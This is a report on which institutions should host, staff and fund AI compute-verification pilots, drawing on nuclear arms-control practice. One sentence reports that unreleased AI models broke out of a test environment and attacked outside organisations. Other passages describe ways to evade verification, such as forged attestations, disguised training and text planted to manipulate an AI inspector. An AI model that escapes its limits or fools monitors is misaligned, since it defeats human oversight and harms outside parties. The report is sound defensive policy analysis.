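# Which institutions should host and fund AI verification pilots

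## What an AI verification pilot is and who runs them now

An AI verification pilot is a trial of tools that let one party check what another party does with its AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to build and run AI models. The trial takes place on operating hardware, before any agreement depends on the tools. The claim is the statement that the pilot checks, for example "this data centre only runs AI models and does not train them". The prover is the party whose computing is checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The host is the institution whose site the pilot uses and whose rules it follows.

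### Why a promise is not enough

To train a model, many chips work together, often for weeks, to adjust its numerical parameters (its weights) until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Suppose two rival states fear that AI is improving faster than anyone can control, and each agrees to reserve certain large data centres for inference. Each could keep using its existing models, but neither would build a stronger one at those sites. This promise is the first example claim in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, England, that develops verification equipment. It also fits a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, IFP suggests that if such research became dangerous, governments should encourage companies to move chips and staff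 from it to inference, new applications and safety work.

An operator could keep this promise while its models designed their own successor, as long as the successor was trained somewhere else. This is because a model doing research is running inference. Negotiators would probably want further claims as well. Amodo suggests two: that the model on a given cluster is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data.

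According to IFP, every party that automates its AI research adds to a shared risk, but each may gain economic or military power by ignoring that risk. Each therefore has a reason to break its promise while claiming to comply. Inside one country, the threat of legal action may be enough to deter this without new technology, but no court can compel both the US and Chinese governments. IFP expects that a reliable international agreement today would require either intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections, or shutting down data centres. Inspectors could learn a company's trade secrets or see its customers' data, and a shutdown would stop the inference that both sides wanted to keep.

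IFP points to nuclear arms control, where states often would not enter an agreement unless they could verify it. Counting AI chips resembles counting warheads, but the same chip can switch between serving customers and training a model within a day, so a verifier has to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

### The techniques that a pilot may test

Metering means inferring the type of workload from outside measurements, such as power draw or network traffic. Large training jobs keep their chips busy and synchronized, so power use is high and rises and falls in coordinated peaks. Inference tends to draw less power, and more evenly. A simple meter on the supply line could therefore give evidence for or against the inference-only claim without help from the chip maker and without any model or customer data leaving the building. IFP considers it an open question whether metering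 would still work if an operator disguised training as inference or tampered with the meter. Disguising training may be possible but expensive, and tamper-evident enclosures would help protect the meter.

In attestation, a chip or server produces a signed report about its identity and the software it runs, and the verifier checks the signature. For the inference-only claim, the report would have to show that every server was running an approved inference program. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, already sells some of this under the name Confidential Computing, and IFP thinks chip makers could improve it a great deal. The verifier has to trust the chip maker and trust that the prover, which holds the hardware, cannot extract the signing key.

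IFP compares recomputation to a tax audit. The prover keeps a log of the work its chips did, and the verifier re-runs a small random sample on trusted hardware to check whether the results match. If a fraction *f* of the log is false, and a false entry always produces a mismatch, a sample of *n* entries catches at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one entry in a hundred is false, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, however long the log is. Honest re-runs can differ slightly because chips may add numbers in a different order, so the verifier must allow some tolerance, which a cheating prover will try to exploit. The sample also covers only work that appears in the log, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the log accounts for everything the chips did. Network taps, which copy the traffic passing along a cable, can help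 provide this evidence.

A trusted AI inspector is the most speculative of the techniques. Both parties would agree on an AI system and let it read material that neither would show to the other's staff, such as source code or full activity logs. It would give a minimal answer, such as yes or no to "did this site only run inference?", and the parties would then wipe its memory. The prover might plant text in its own files to manipulate the inspector, and IFP expects a constant contest between such attacks and defences. The inspector would also have to stay within the limits set for it. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. A government would have good reason to ask for strong evidence that a comparable system would stay within its limits before giving it access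 to its most sensitive data centres.

None of these techniques looks sufficient alone. IFP would combine several, and Amodo would also add the older methods of intelligence, whistleblowing and audits. These older methods also matter because all four techniques examine a data centre that the prover has declared, and cannot find a secret one. IFP leaves that task to intelligence agencies, using satellite images, infrared sensing and information about the chip supply chain. Even a very successful pilot would therefore provide only part of what an agreement needs.

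### What a pilot adds to a laboratory demonstration

In a laboratory demonstration, a research team runs a workload of its choice on its own server and shows, for example, that it can distinguish training from inference with a power meter. This step is necessary, but the team controls every condition and nobody present wants the meter to fail.

A pilot uses live workloads. Inference traffic rises and falls with the time of day, several models share the same machines, and work stops when hardware breaks. Under these conditions, a method that works on clean test runs may raise false alarms, which would amount to accusations of cheating under an international agreement.

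A pilot also has an operator, who must keep a service running and bears the cost if verification equipment slows it down. The operator also has secrets to protect and will object to a tap or meter that reveals more than it should. These objections are useful findings. IFP says that testbeds and prize contests can produce components and expose their weaknesses, but will not necessarily show how the components fit together in a data centre that runs frontier workloads at acceptable cost.

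Finally, a pilot includes a red team, a group that tries to defeat the verification system and reports how it did so. For the inference-only claim, the red team would try to train a model inside the data centre without the verifier noticing. IFP argues that any agreement that needs verification gives both sides strong incentives to break it and to tamper with the equipment, so developers will have to keep repairing their safeguards as new exploits appear. It proposes a contest in which each team would receive a small cluster, drawing less than about one megawatt, and enter into mock agreements with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement undetected and to teams that proved another team had broken one.

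A country can run a pilot alone, without a treaty or a rival. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), cites the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing confidential information. A country acting as both inspector and inspected can answer that question, but it can't find out whether a foreign government would believe the result. Much of the disagreement about who should host AI pilots comes from this difference.

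### The size of the field

Very few organisations do this work. Amodo, which Milton runs, is building an inference verification pilot in Sheffield, and the startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed in which a government-funded red team attacks the verification tools. Milton counts fewer than a dozen projects worldwide, and as of August 2026 fewer than three with more than five full-time staff. IFP reports that most of the promising verification technologies do not yet have a working prototype.

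Estimates of how many people work on AI verification differ by a factor of three. IFP puts the number at "barely 50", and calls even that optimistic. Milton's figure is about 15 full-time engineers. Neither explains how they counted, but they most likely counted different groups. "People working on it" can include part-time researchers, doctoral students and policy specialists, whereas Milton counts only full-time engineers, so both figures could be correct. The lower one is probably the better guide for a funder who wants to know how many people could install and maintain equipment in a data centre next year.

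The estimates are not fully independent, since IFP thanks Milton for comments on its report. Milton also discloses a commercial interest in the subject, and both sources use the small numbers to argue for more spending. Still, unless the true figure is many times higher, a handful of simultaneous pilots would exhaust the supply of experienced staff.

### Who is asking for the tools

Demand for AI verification has grown faster than the field. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported a day later, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that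 a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development would need, but did not ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. They said the laboratories therefore want government-backed guidance under which someone can verify that a slowdown is happening.

The statement is evidence that people close to the technology want the option to exist, but it is weaker evidence that their employers would open a data centre to a verifier. IFP notes that the request is general enough to cover many different policies.

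Governments have moved more slowly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their official statements differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

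It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover methods for testing models and a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither the Xinhua nor the AsiaOne account mentions verification. At the same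 summit Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Nobody can yet check a commitment about military decisions either. IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. This remains a proposal, and it would meet a practical obstacle because the two countries' hardware is becoming less alike. Bessent said Chinese buyers were placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced NVIDIA chip they can obtain under licence, as China tries to build its own supply. Amodo and Lucid both test on NVIDIA chips, so success in their pilots would not by itself show that the same tools work in a Chinese data centre.

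Several groups therefore have an interest in the trials, but none is responsible for them. IFP finds that no organisation has a mandate to get verification tools ready to deploy in case governments or companies need them soon. The firms that have started are small, and the two most important governments have not announced a plan for verification in their dialogue.

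## The jobs in a pilot and how to judge who should do them

A government that wants a verification pilot has to decide where to run it, and the word "host" can make this sound like the only decision. A pilot involves at least seven jobs, which different institutions can do:

- operating the site, which means keeping the data centre running, admitting people and enforcing its rules;
- building the verification equipment, and repairing it;
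- writing the test plan, which sets out the claims, the attacks to try and the results that would count as a pass;
- attacking the system, which is the red team's work;
- judging the result;
- publishing it;
- paying for all of this.

A pilot's judge should report how often the system failed and how sure the testers are, and leave the political decision to others. A technical judge can report that the red team hid a training job in four attempts out of twenty, but only a government can decide whether that result is good enough to sign an agreement. In early 1963, the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

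### Jobs to keep apart

The builder should not write the test plan. Engineers defend a system against the attacks they have thought of, and a test plan they wrote would mostly cover those. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, similarly recommends that auditors choose their own methods and measures, and widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. It also recommends writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. In a pilot, this would stop a builder from lowering the pass mark after poor results.

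The builder should not provide the final red team or the judge either, because a sceptic will learn little from a company's failure to break its own product. The builder's staff should still attack their own work during development, since this costs little and finds the obvious flaws.

It is also better if the red team does not judge the result. If the team reports that it could not get in, the system may be strong or the attempt may have been weak, and the team is badly placed to say which. A separate judge can read the attack logs, find out how many months the team spent on the attacks, and ask a second team to repeat some of them.

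Neither the builder nor the site operator should be able to veto publication, because a bad result could cost the builder sales and expose weaknesses in the operator's building. But both need a chance to correct mistakes and to protect details that would endanger a live service if published. Brundage and colleagues would give companies fixed opportunities to do this, put their objections on record, and send disputes about redaction to arbitration.

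Finally, the builder should not choose and pay the red team. The evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A technical agency made unannounced visits to re-measure a random sample of the readings, with a 20 per cent chance of a check. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

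Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers allowed for differences between auditors. The system therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of auditors. Gujarat already had safeguards on paper, such as recertification every two years and the threat of decertification for inaccurate reports, but false reporting was still common.

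The researchers introduced their changes together, so they cannot tell which one had the largest effect. Measuring emissions is also simpler than attacking a security system. A second team can repeat a pollution reading, but nobody knows beforehand how many flaws a good red team should find. Still, the experiment is a good reason to have someone other than the builder select the red team, and to set aside money to repeat a sample of its attacks.

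One institution can both operate the site and attack the system, with some care. Under a real agreement the prover would run the data centre and know its wiring, maintenance hours and staff, so an operator's own security team can imitate a cheating prover quite realistically. But an operator with users to serve may forbid attacks that could damage servers or interrupt the service, and a cheating state might use those attacks. Someone other than the operator should approve the list of forbidden attacks, and the list should be reported with the result.

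Engineering can resolve some conflicts of interest. For recomputation, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the prover and the verifier each supply computers they trust, then cross-check the results. Neither has to rely on the other's machines, and they do not need to find a third party whose machines both accept.

Seven separate institutions would be too many for a field with perhaps 15 full-time engineers. If a funder can insist on only one separation, it should keep the builder out of the test plan, the final attack, the judging and the decision to publish. One institution can more safely combine the other jobs, particularly if the contracts are public.

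### What independence adds to a result

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives a way to estimate what a conflict of interest costs. Let *p* be the probability that a sceptic initially gives to the system being sound. Let *a* be the probability that a sound system passes the pilot, and *b* the probability that an unsound one passes. After a pass, the sceptic's probability that the system is sound should be

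*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI pilot. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is sound, and that a sound system passes with probability 0.9, since even a good system may fail because of a loose cable. If a demanding, independent red team would let an unsound system pass with probability 0.2, a pass raises the sceptic's belief to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. If the sceptic instead thinks the red team is too close to the builder, and puts the probability of an unsound system passing at 0.6, a pass raises the belief to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent, even if the equipment, the attacks and the written result are identical.

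The relevant value of *b* here is the sceptic's own estimate. Even if a red team is scrupulous, officials in Beijing will use a figure closer to 0.6 if they believe it takes orders from Washington. Perceived independence is therefore one of the criteria for choosing an institution. Lack of skill does similar damage, because an honest red team that cannot carry out a physical attack on a server will also let unsound systems pass.

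The starting point matters too. A government that starts at 10 per cent would reach 33 per cent after a pass from the demanding team and 14 per cent after a pass from the friendly one. A single pilot is therefore unlikely to persuade a deeply suspicious government, whoever runs it.

Hidden failures weaken a result in the same way. A builder might repeat the demanding test up to three times and announce only a pass. If the attempts are independent, an unsound system has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, of passing at least once. A sceptic who starts out 50 per cent confident that the system is sound, and knows how the builder behaves, should become about 67 per cent confident after hearing of a pass, instead of 82 per cent. Promising before testing to publish every result prevents this loss of confidence if the sceptic believes the promise.

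Gujarat provides a real example. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 per cent. So 93 per cent passed, although only 41 per cent complied. Even if the auditors passed every compliant plant, a pass raised the probability of compliance from 41 per cent to just 44 per cent (41/93), so it gave almost no information on this pollutant.

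### Lucid's testbed in Europe

Lucid Computing's testbed puts several of these separations into practice. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the site is a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid builds and repairs the verification equipment. The institute runs the live workloads, writes the test plan and has technical authority over the attacks. Lucid does not review the plan in advance. Before testing, the two agree on how to publish the results, including negative ones. Lucid has given itself 18 months.

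The first version uses two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. It tests three claims: where the chips are, how the operator is using them, and which model is loaded on them.

Each computing job needs a signed manifest that declares what the chips will do. A small control module, which starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware (the low-level software built into the components), gives the server an identity that an auditor can match to a physical location, and signs the power readings. The processors attest to the software and model. A programmable network card and a traffic-limiting device restrict what enters and leaves, and they record measurements of the traffic but not its contents. A separate computer inside the cluster compares all of this with the manifest and issues a receipt. The receipts form a cryptographic chain, which makes it hard to alter or remove an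 earlier one without being detected. To run something other than the declared job, an operator would have to fool several of these instruments at once and in a consistent way.

The types of attack that Lucid says it expects from the red team include replacing firmware chips, forging attestations, falsifying power readings, sneaking data through the network and physically tampering with the hardware. Lucid therefore knows roughly which attacks to expect, but not the red team's plan.

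There are four acceptance targets:

- estimates of computing work from power readings should be within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks;
- the system should detect an unauthorised change in the chips' location;
- it should detect network traffic above approved thresholds;
- Lucid should fix every vulnerability from the test cycle that rates as "high" or "critical" on the usual severity scale.

Publishing such targets early is good practice, but these are incomplete. Only the power target has a figure for accuracy. Lucid gives no minimum probability of detecting a move or excess traffic, or maximum rate of false alarms. An error of 10 per cent could also matter a great deal at a larger scale. If it is a constant bias rather than noise that averages out over time, it could hide the work of one or two chips in this testbed, but of 10,000 in a cluster of 100,000.

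The repair target is the weakest of the four as a measure of security. A system with twenty serious holes would meet it once Lucid had patched them all, and the target does not require the red team to attack again afterwards. The target could also miss some ways of cheating, because an operator who disguises training as inference may not need to exploit any software vulnerability.

Lucid acknowledges other limits. Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and Lucid has no solution yet for scaling up to 100,000, where the hardest problems would be the number of devices and ensuring that they were installed correctly. The system cannot detect undeclared chips. Physical signals such as power use or timing can leak secrets through side channels, which Lucid expects to measure and limit but not eliminate. It does not consider the result ready for a treaty.

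Lucid does not name the institute, its country or the project's funder, or say who will judge whether the system has met the targets. An outsider cannot tell whether Lucid pays the institute, or whether the institute would suffer if the project failed. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships of this kind. They note that AI companies currently negotiate each outside assessment privately and sometimes do not disclose who the assessors are.

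All of this also comes from the builder, which wrote it before there were any attack results. Amodo confirms the main points and adds that the red team publishes the results itself, but its post presents the two firms' projects as joint work, so it is not an independent check. The separation of builder and attacker is still the most useful part of the design for other pilots to copy. They should also name the institute and the source of the money, and appoint a separate judge.

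Lucid has a second site, in Sunnyvale, California, where it controls access itself. According to Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, qualified researchers can install monitoring equipment there for free if they commit to publishing their findings. The site has one cabinet so far, and Lucid does not guarantee that it will contain AI chips. The site could be a good place to practise installing a power meter, but because Lucid decides who may enter, it is in a weaker position to offer independent evidence about its own equipment.

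### Four criteria as questions

Facts that a funder can check in a contract, a staff list or a visitor policy are more useful than an institution's description of itself, because almost any institution will claim to be expert and independent. These facts will differ from job to job, so it makes sense to check them separately for the site operator and the red team.

**Technical depth.** Has the institution installed equipment in a running AI cluster, and did the cluster keep working? How many people can it assign full time, and for how many months? Which comparable systems has its red team broken? Milton thinks that red-teaming verification tools takes as much skill as states use in cyber attack and defence. The red team also needs physical skills, because a team that works only in software would not test whether chips withstand physical attacks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a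 May meeting held by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, warns that the security features in today's chips usually offer limited protection against sophisticated attacks of this kind.

A low price can also be a warning sign. In Gujarat, plants could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them. If a red team quotes less than its attacks would plausibly cost, a funder should find out which attacks it plans to skip.

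**Perceived independence** depends on who selected the red team, who pays it, whether the payer can end the contract after an unwelcome finding, and whether anyone on the team owns shares in the builder or expects to work there soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditing roles. Because this criterion is about perception, the funder also has to name the audience. A red team from a British government institute might satisfy a British minister but not a Chinese official.

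**Secrecy rules.** Before the pilot starts, an institution should know which nationalities can enter the site and how long approval takes. It should also know what data may leave the building, who has to clear a report before publication, and whether that office has ever blocked a comparable one. Otherwise it will probably have to find out halfway through, when delay is more expensive.

**International acceptability.** A pilot is more likely to be accepted abroad if experts from the rival state have agreed to the test plan in writing, if they will attend and may bring their own instruments, and if their government has said it would consider the result. Each of these is stronger evidence than a country's general reputation for neutrality. How much each criterion should count depends on the pilot's purpose. For example, a national pilot that only aims to find engineering flaws can fail to meet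 all of these conditions with little harm.

### Three kinds of secrecy

"We can't share that" may refer to three different obstacles, each with a different solution. Suppose a Chinese engineer on a red team in an American data centre wants to open a server and read its network card's firmware.

The firmware may be a trade secret, in which case the company that owns it can agree to show it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This can take lawyers some time, but it does not require a state's permission.

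Export controls may apply even if the company agrees. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even when nothing leaves the country, and the company then needs a government licence. Universities face such rules too, and academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Before signing a contract, the pilot's organisers should therefore establish the nationalities of its staff and the information each person needs.

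Classification is the hardest of the three to work around, especially at nuclear weapons laboratories. If the server also handles state secrets, the engineer would need a security clearance, which a state will almost never give to a citizen of a rival. The company's consent would be irrelevant, and officials might have to review the red team's report. The practical solution is usually to use another site or a separate cluster outside the secure area.

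The verifier may have secrets as well. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes work on audits in which the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps its tests private, as they may contain classified data. A red team also has reason to be careful, because a full account of a successful attack would show others how to cheat. Lucid plans to publish its red-team methods and results. Daley would publish some work but give the more sensitive tests to a panel whose members have security clearance or the trust of both sides. The panel would protect the methods and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

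Daley's approach is safer, but readers who cannot see the attacks have to guess how demanding they were, and a suspicious reader will guess a high value for *b* in the Bayes example. A reasonable compromise is to immediately publish the categories of attack, the effort spent on each and the success rate, then release the details after the builder has fixed the flaw. Some flaws will have no fix, and those will probably require a panel.

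### Testing together with a rival

The simplest way to make a result acceptable to a rival might be to invite the rival to help produce it. Bucknall and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the international relations scholar Robert Trager, examined whether such work is too dangerous. They consider four risks of cooperating on technical AI safety:

- the work might advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone;
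- it might help the rival's capabilities more than one's own;
- it might expose sensitive information about strategic technology;
- it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool.

They assess these risks in four areas of work: verification, shared protocols and best practices, shared infrastructure, and the evaluation of AI models. They judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation.

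The case for verification is strongest on the first two risks. A method for measuring how much computing a training run used probably does not help anyone train a better model, and the parties can limit their claims to facts both already know. Working together also has benefits, because each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped design, and the tool is more likely to work with both sides' hardware.

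The other two risks are more serious. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that developing verification hardware may require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its equipment and vulnerabilities. A rival could also plant a "verification backdoor" that let it cheat while appearing to comply. The researchers suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

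Their conclusion is a qualitative judgement about research areas, and they do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. It does not amount to approval for every joint pilot, because a pilot runs on operating hardware and so also involves shared infrastructure, which they consider more difficult. A joint red team would be more difficult still. If it learned how to extract a signing key from a widely used chip, both governments would know how to attack other data centres that contain the same chip.

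Daley thinks the problem could get worse as analysis improves. Even a series of narrow compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. A rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A state that fears this may restrict access, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance and more likely to demand further access.

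These worries apply much more to some tools than to others. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A power meter on a supply cable is similar. It provides only coarse information, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as an advantage where leaks are the main concern. Its designers also need to know much less about the chip than people writing attestation firmware do. A first joint test should probably start with such a meter, on a cluster that runs publicly available models and has no military users.

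For more sensitive tools, the two sides could test in parallel. Daley suggests that early work might begin with national or unofficial exercises. The two sides could agree on an open design and a list of threats, and each could then build a copy at home and have its own experts attack it. Neither would have to let in the other's engineers, reveal its best attacks or rely on the other's red team. Each government would learn whether the design is sound, but someone both sides trust would still have to inspect the device in the other country's data centre to check that it follows that design.

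## Nuclear weapons laboratories as hosts

The US Department of Energy oversees three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their counterparts abroad include VNIIEF in Sarov, Russia, and the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The American and Russian laboratories have spent decades working on how to prove something about a secret object to a rival without revealing the secret, a problem that AI verification shares. This experience is the main reason to consider them as hosts. The main drawbacks are their secrecy and, for the American laboratories, their growing role in AI.

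### What the laboratories know

An arms inspector may need to confirm that a closed container holds weapons plutonium without learning its exact mass and composition, which are secret. A verifier of the inference-only claim has a similar task, because the prover will not reveal its models or its customers' data.

The laboratories also make equipment that shows whether someone has tampered with it. Sandia develops tags, which identify an object, and seals, which reveal whether anyone has opened it. Sandia also tests new ideas in exercises with foreign partners, according to the National Academies' *MDV at the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (2021). An AI pilot would need similar protection for its power meters, network taps and server cabinets.

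Seals support a chain of custody, a record showing that the object at one checkpoint is the same object that left the last one. For example, American, Russian and international experts planned how inspectors could track weapons plutonium through a plant that would convert it into reactor fuel. Inspectors would check the sealed containers going in, monitor the plant's perimeter and measure all the plutonium coming out, but would enter the plant only about once a year. A similar system for AI could track chips from delivery to their place in a rack, and later to disposal. This would help with the installation problem Lucid expects in large clusters.

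Finally, the laboratories know how two parties that distrust each other can both check the inspection equipment. The host needs to certify that a device will not leak secrets or endanger the building, and the inspector needs to authenticate it by confirming that it measures what it should and contains no hidden way to fake a result.

The closest existing work to metering may be at Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy laboratory. The National Academies describe a test bed there, at a reactor and a processing plant, where researchers compare several kinds of outside signal with the operator's declared activities.

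### How an information barrier works

An information barrier lets a machine make a revealing measurement but shows the inspector only a simple answer. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a design by American and Russian laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. The design, known as the AVNG, works like this:

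1. The closed container goes into a shielded chamber, where one detector counts neutrons and another measures gamma rays.
2. A shielded cable carries the signals to simple computers in a tamper-evident cabinet. These have no hard drives. They keep secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off, and their software is in memory that nobody can rewrite.
3. The computers check three attributes: whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as in weapons plutonium), and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold.
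4. A one-way link sends only yes or no answers to a display outside.
5. A separate "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone breaks in, which erases the secret data.

The inspector also needs a reason to trust that the lights show the correct result. The AVNG therefore has an open mode, in which the parties measure plutonium that is not secret and the inspector can see all the data. The watchdog and the measuring electronics share only a power supply, so the electronics receive no signal about which mode they are in. This makes it harder to hide a program that gives correct results for test samples and false results for secret ones.

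An AI counterpart could follow the same steps. Sensors would record a cluster's power use and count the data passing between servers. A sealed computer, running software that both parties had inspected, would calculate how closely the chips' power use rose and fell together and how much data they exchanged. Large training jobs usually score high on both. The computer would show a green light if the scores were within the agreed limits for "consistent with inference only" and a red light if they were not. In open mode, the parties would train and run publicly available models on the same cluster and examine every reading. The computer that issues receipts in Lucid's testbed has a similar role to the sealed computer.

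The open mode suits AI better than plutonium. Langner and colleagues warn that plutonium samples that are safe to show an inspector may be very different from the secret items, so a good result with the samples may not carry over. A public model running on the same chips is a closer substitute for a secret one, and the parties can create as many test jobs as they like.

AI verifiers may sometimes not need a barrier. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the nuclear experts first looked for an instrument that could measure freely but could not pick up secrets, and they turned to barriers only because they found none. A coarse power meter might come close to such an instrument.

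Yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the verifier can choose each question. Suppose a secret mass lies between 0 and 8 kilograms. If the verifier can ask whether it is above 4 kilograms, then whether it is above 2 or 6, each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to about 8 grams. A verifier in an AI pilot could find a cluster's peak power or traffic in the same way. The parties should therefore fix the thresholds and the number of questions before the pilot begins.

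The laboratories also learned that a barrier makes faults hard to repair. American engineers built two prototypes, which they demonstrated in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, and the engineers lost a lot of time finding the causes because the barrier also hid the diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues suggest sending error codes through a one-way link to a display that only the host can see. An AI pilot will need something similar to tell a hardware fault from a real alarm.

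Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, draws on experience at Livermore to argue against developing "advanced information barriers" in general. In Luke's view, a barrier makes sense only for a particular measurement in a particular agreement, after analyzing which secrets could leak and how much harm that would do. For AI, this means choosing the claim to be verified before designing the barrier. A funder should be wary of a laboratory that offers to build a general-purpose barrier and find a use for it later.

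### What does not transfer

Plutonium is rare and radioactive, and an inspector can return the next day to measure a suspicious container. A computation leaves no comparable physical trace. An inspector who arrives after a training run has ended will find the same chips as before, so monitoring equipment has to record events as they happen, or the verifier has to rely on a log.

Operators can also change how an AI training job behaves to fool a detector, which they can't do with plutonium. They can slow the job, spread it across more machines or mix it with inference until the readings fall below the limits. Nuclear laboratories know a lot about how people tamper with instruments, but they would need AI engineers to think of most of these disguises.

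Los Alamos runs a large supercomputer, Venado, so its staff know how to operate AI hardware. But the weapons complex also has different customers from the AI industry, so a pilot at Los Alamos would provide little evidence about what verification costs a commercial service.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about the overall comparison. Baker reviews three groups of nuclear agreements and finds no known major failure by the strongest verification system in each. Weaker predecessors did fail, including the IAEA's earlier inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. That preparation includes secure ways to inspect hardware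 without exposing private data, and an early, incomplete verification system that states could expand quickly.

The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, which is a good argument for starting with modest pilots. This history is less reassuring about the inference-only claim, because Baker considers rules on training large models and assumes that on-chip mechanisms can verify them, which engineers have yet to demonstrate. The record of "no known major failure" also excludes any undiscovered violations.

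### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreement about verification kept it from entering into force for many years. The Soviets preferred to estimate the size of an explosion from distant seismic measurements, which US officials said could be wrong by as much as 100 per cent. The Americans preferred to put a cable in a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave destroys the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the explosion's power. US officials said this method was more accurate, but it required foreign technicians to work at a secret test site.

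The two governments decided to try both methods on two explosions. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both sides took measurements at both sites. Each side also gave the other data on five of its earlier tests, so that both could check their seismic methods against explosions of disclosed size.

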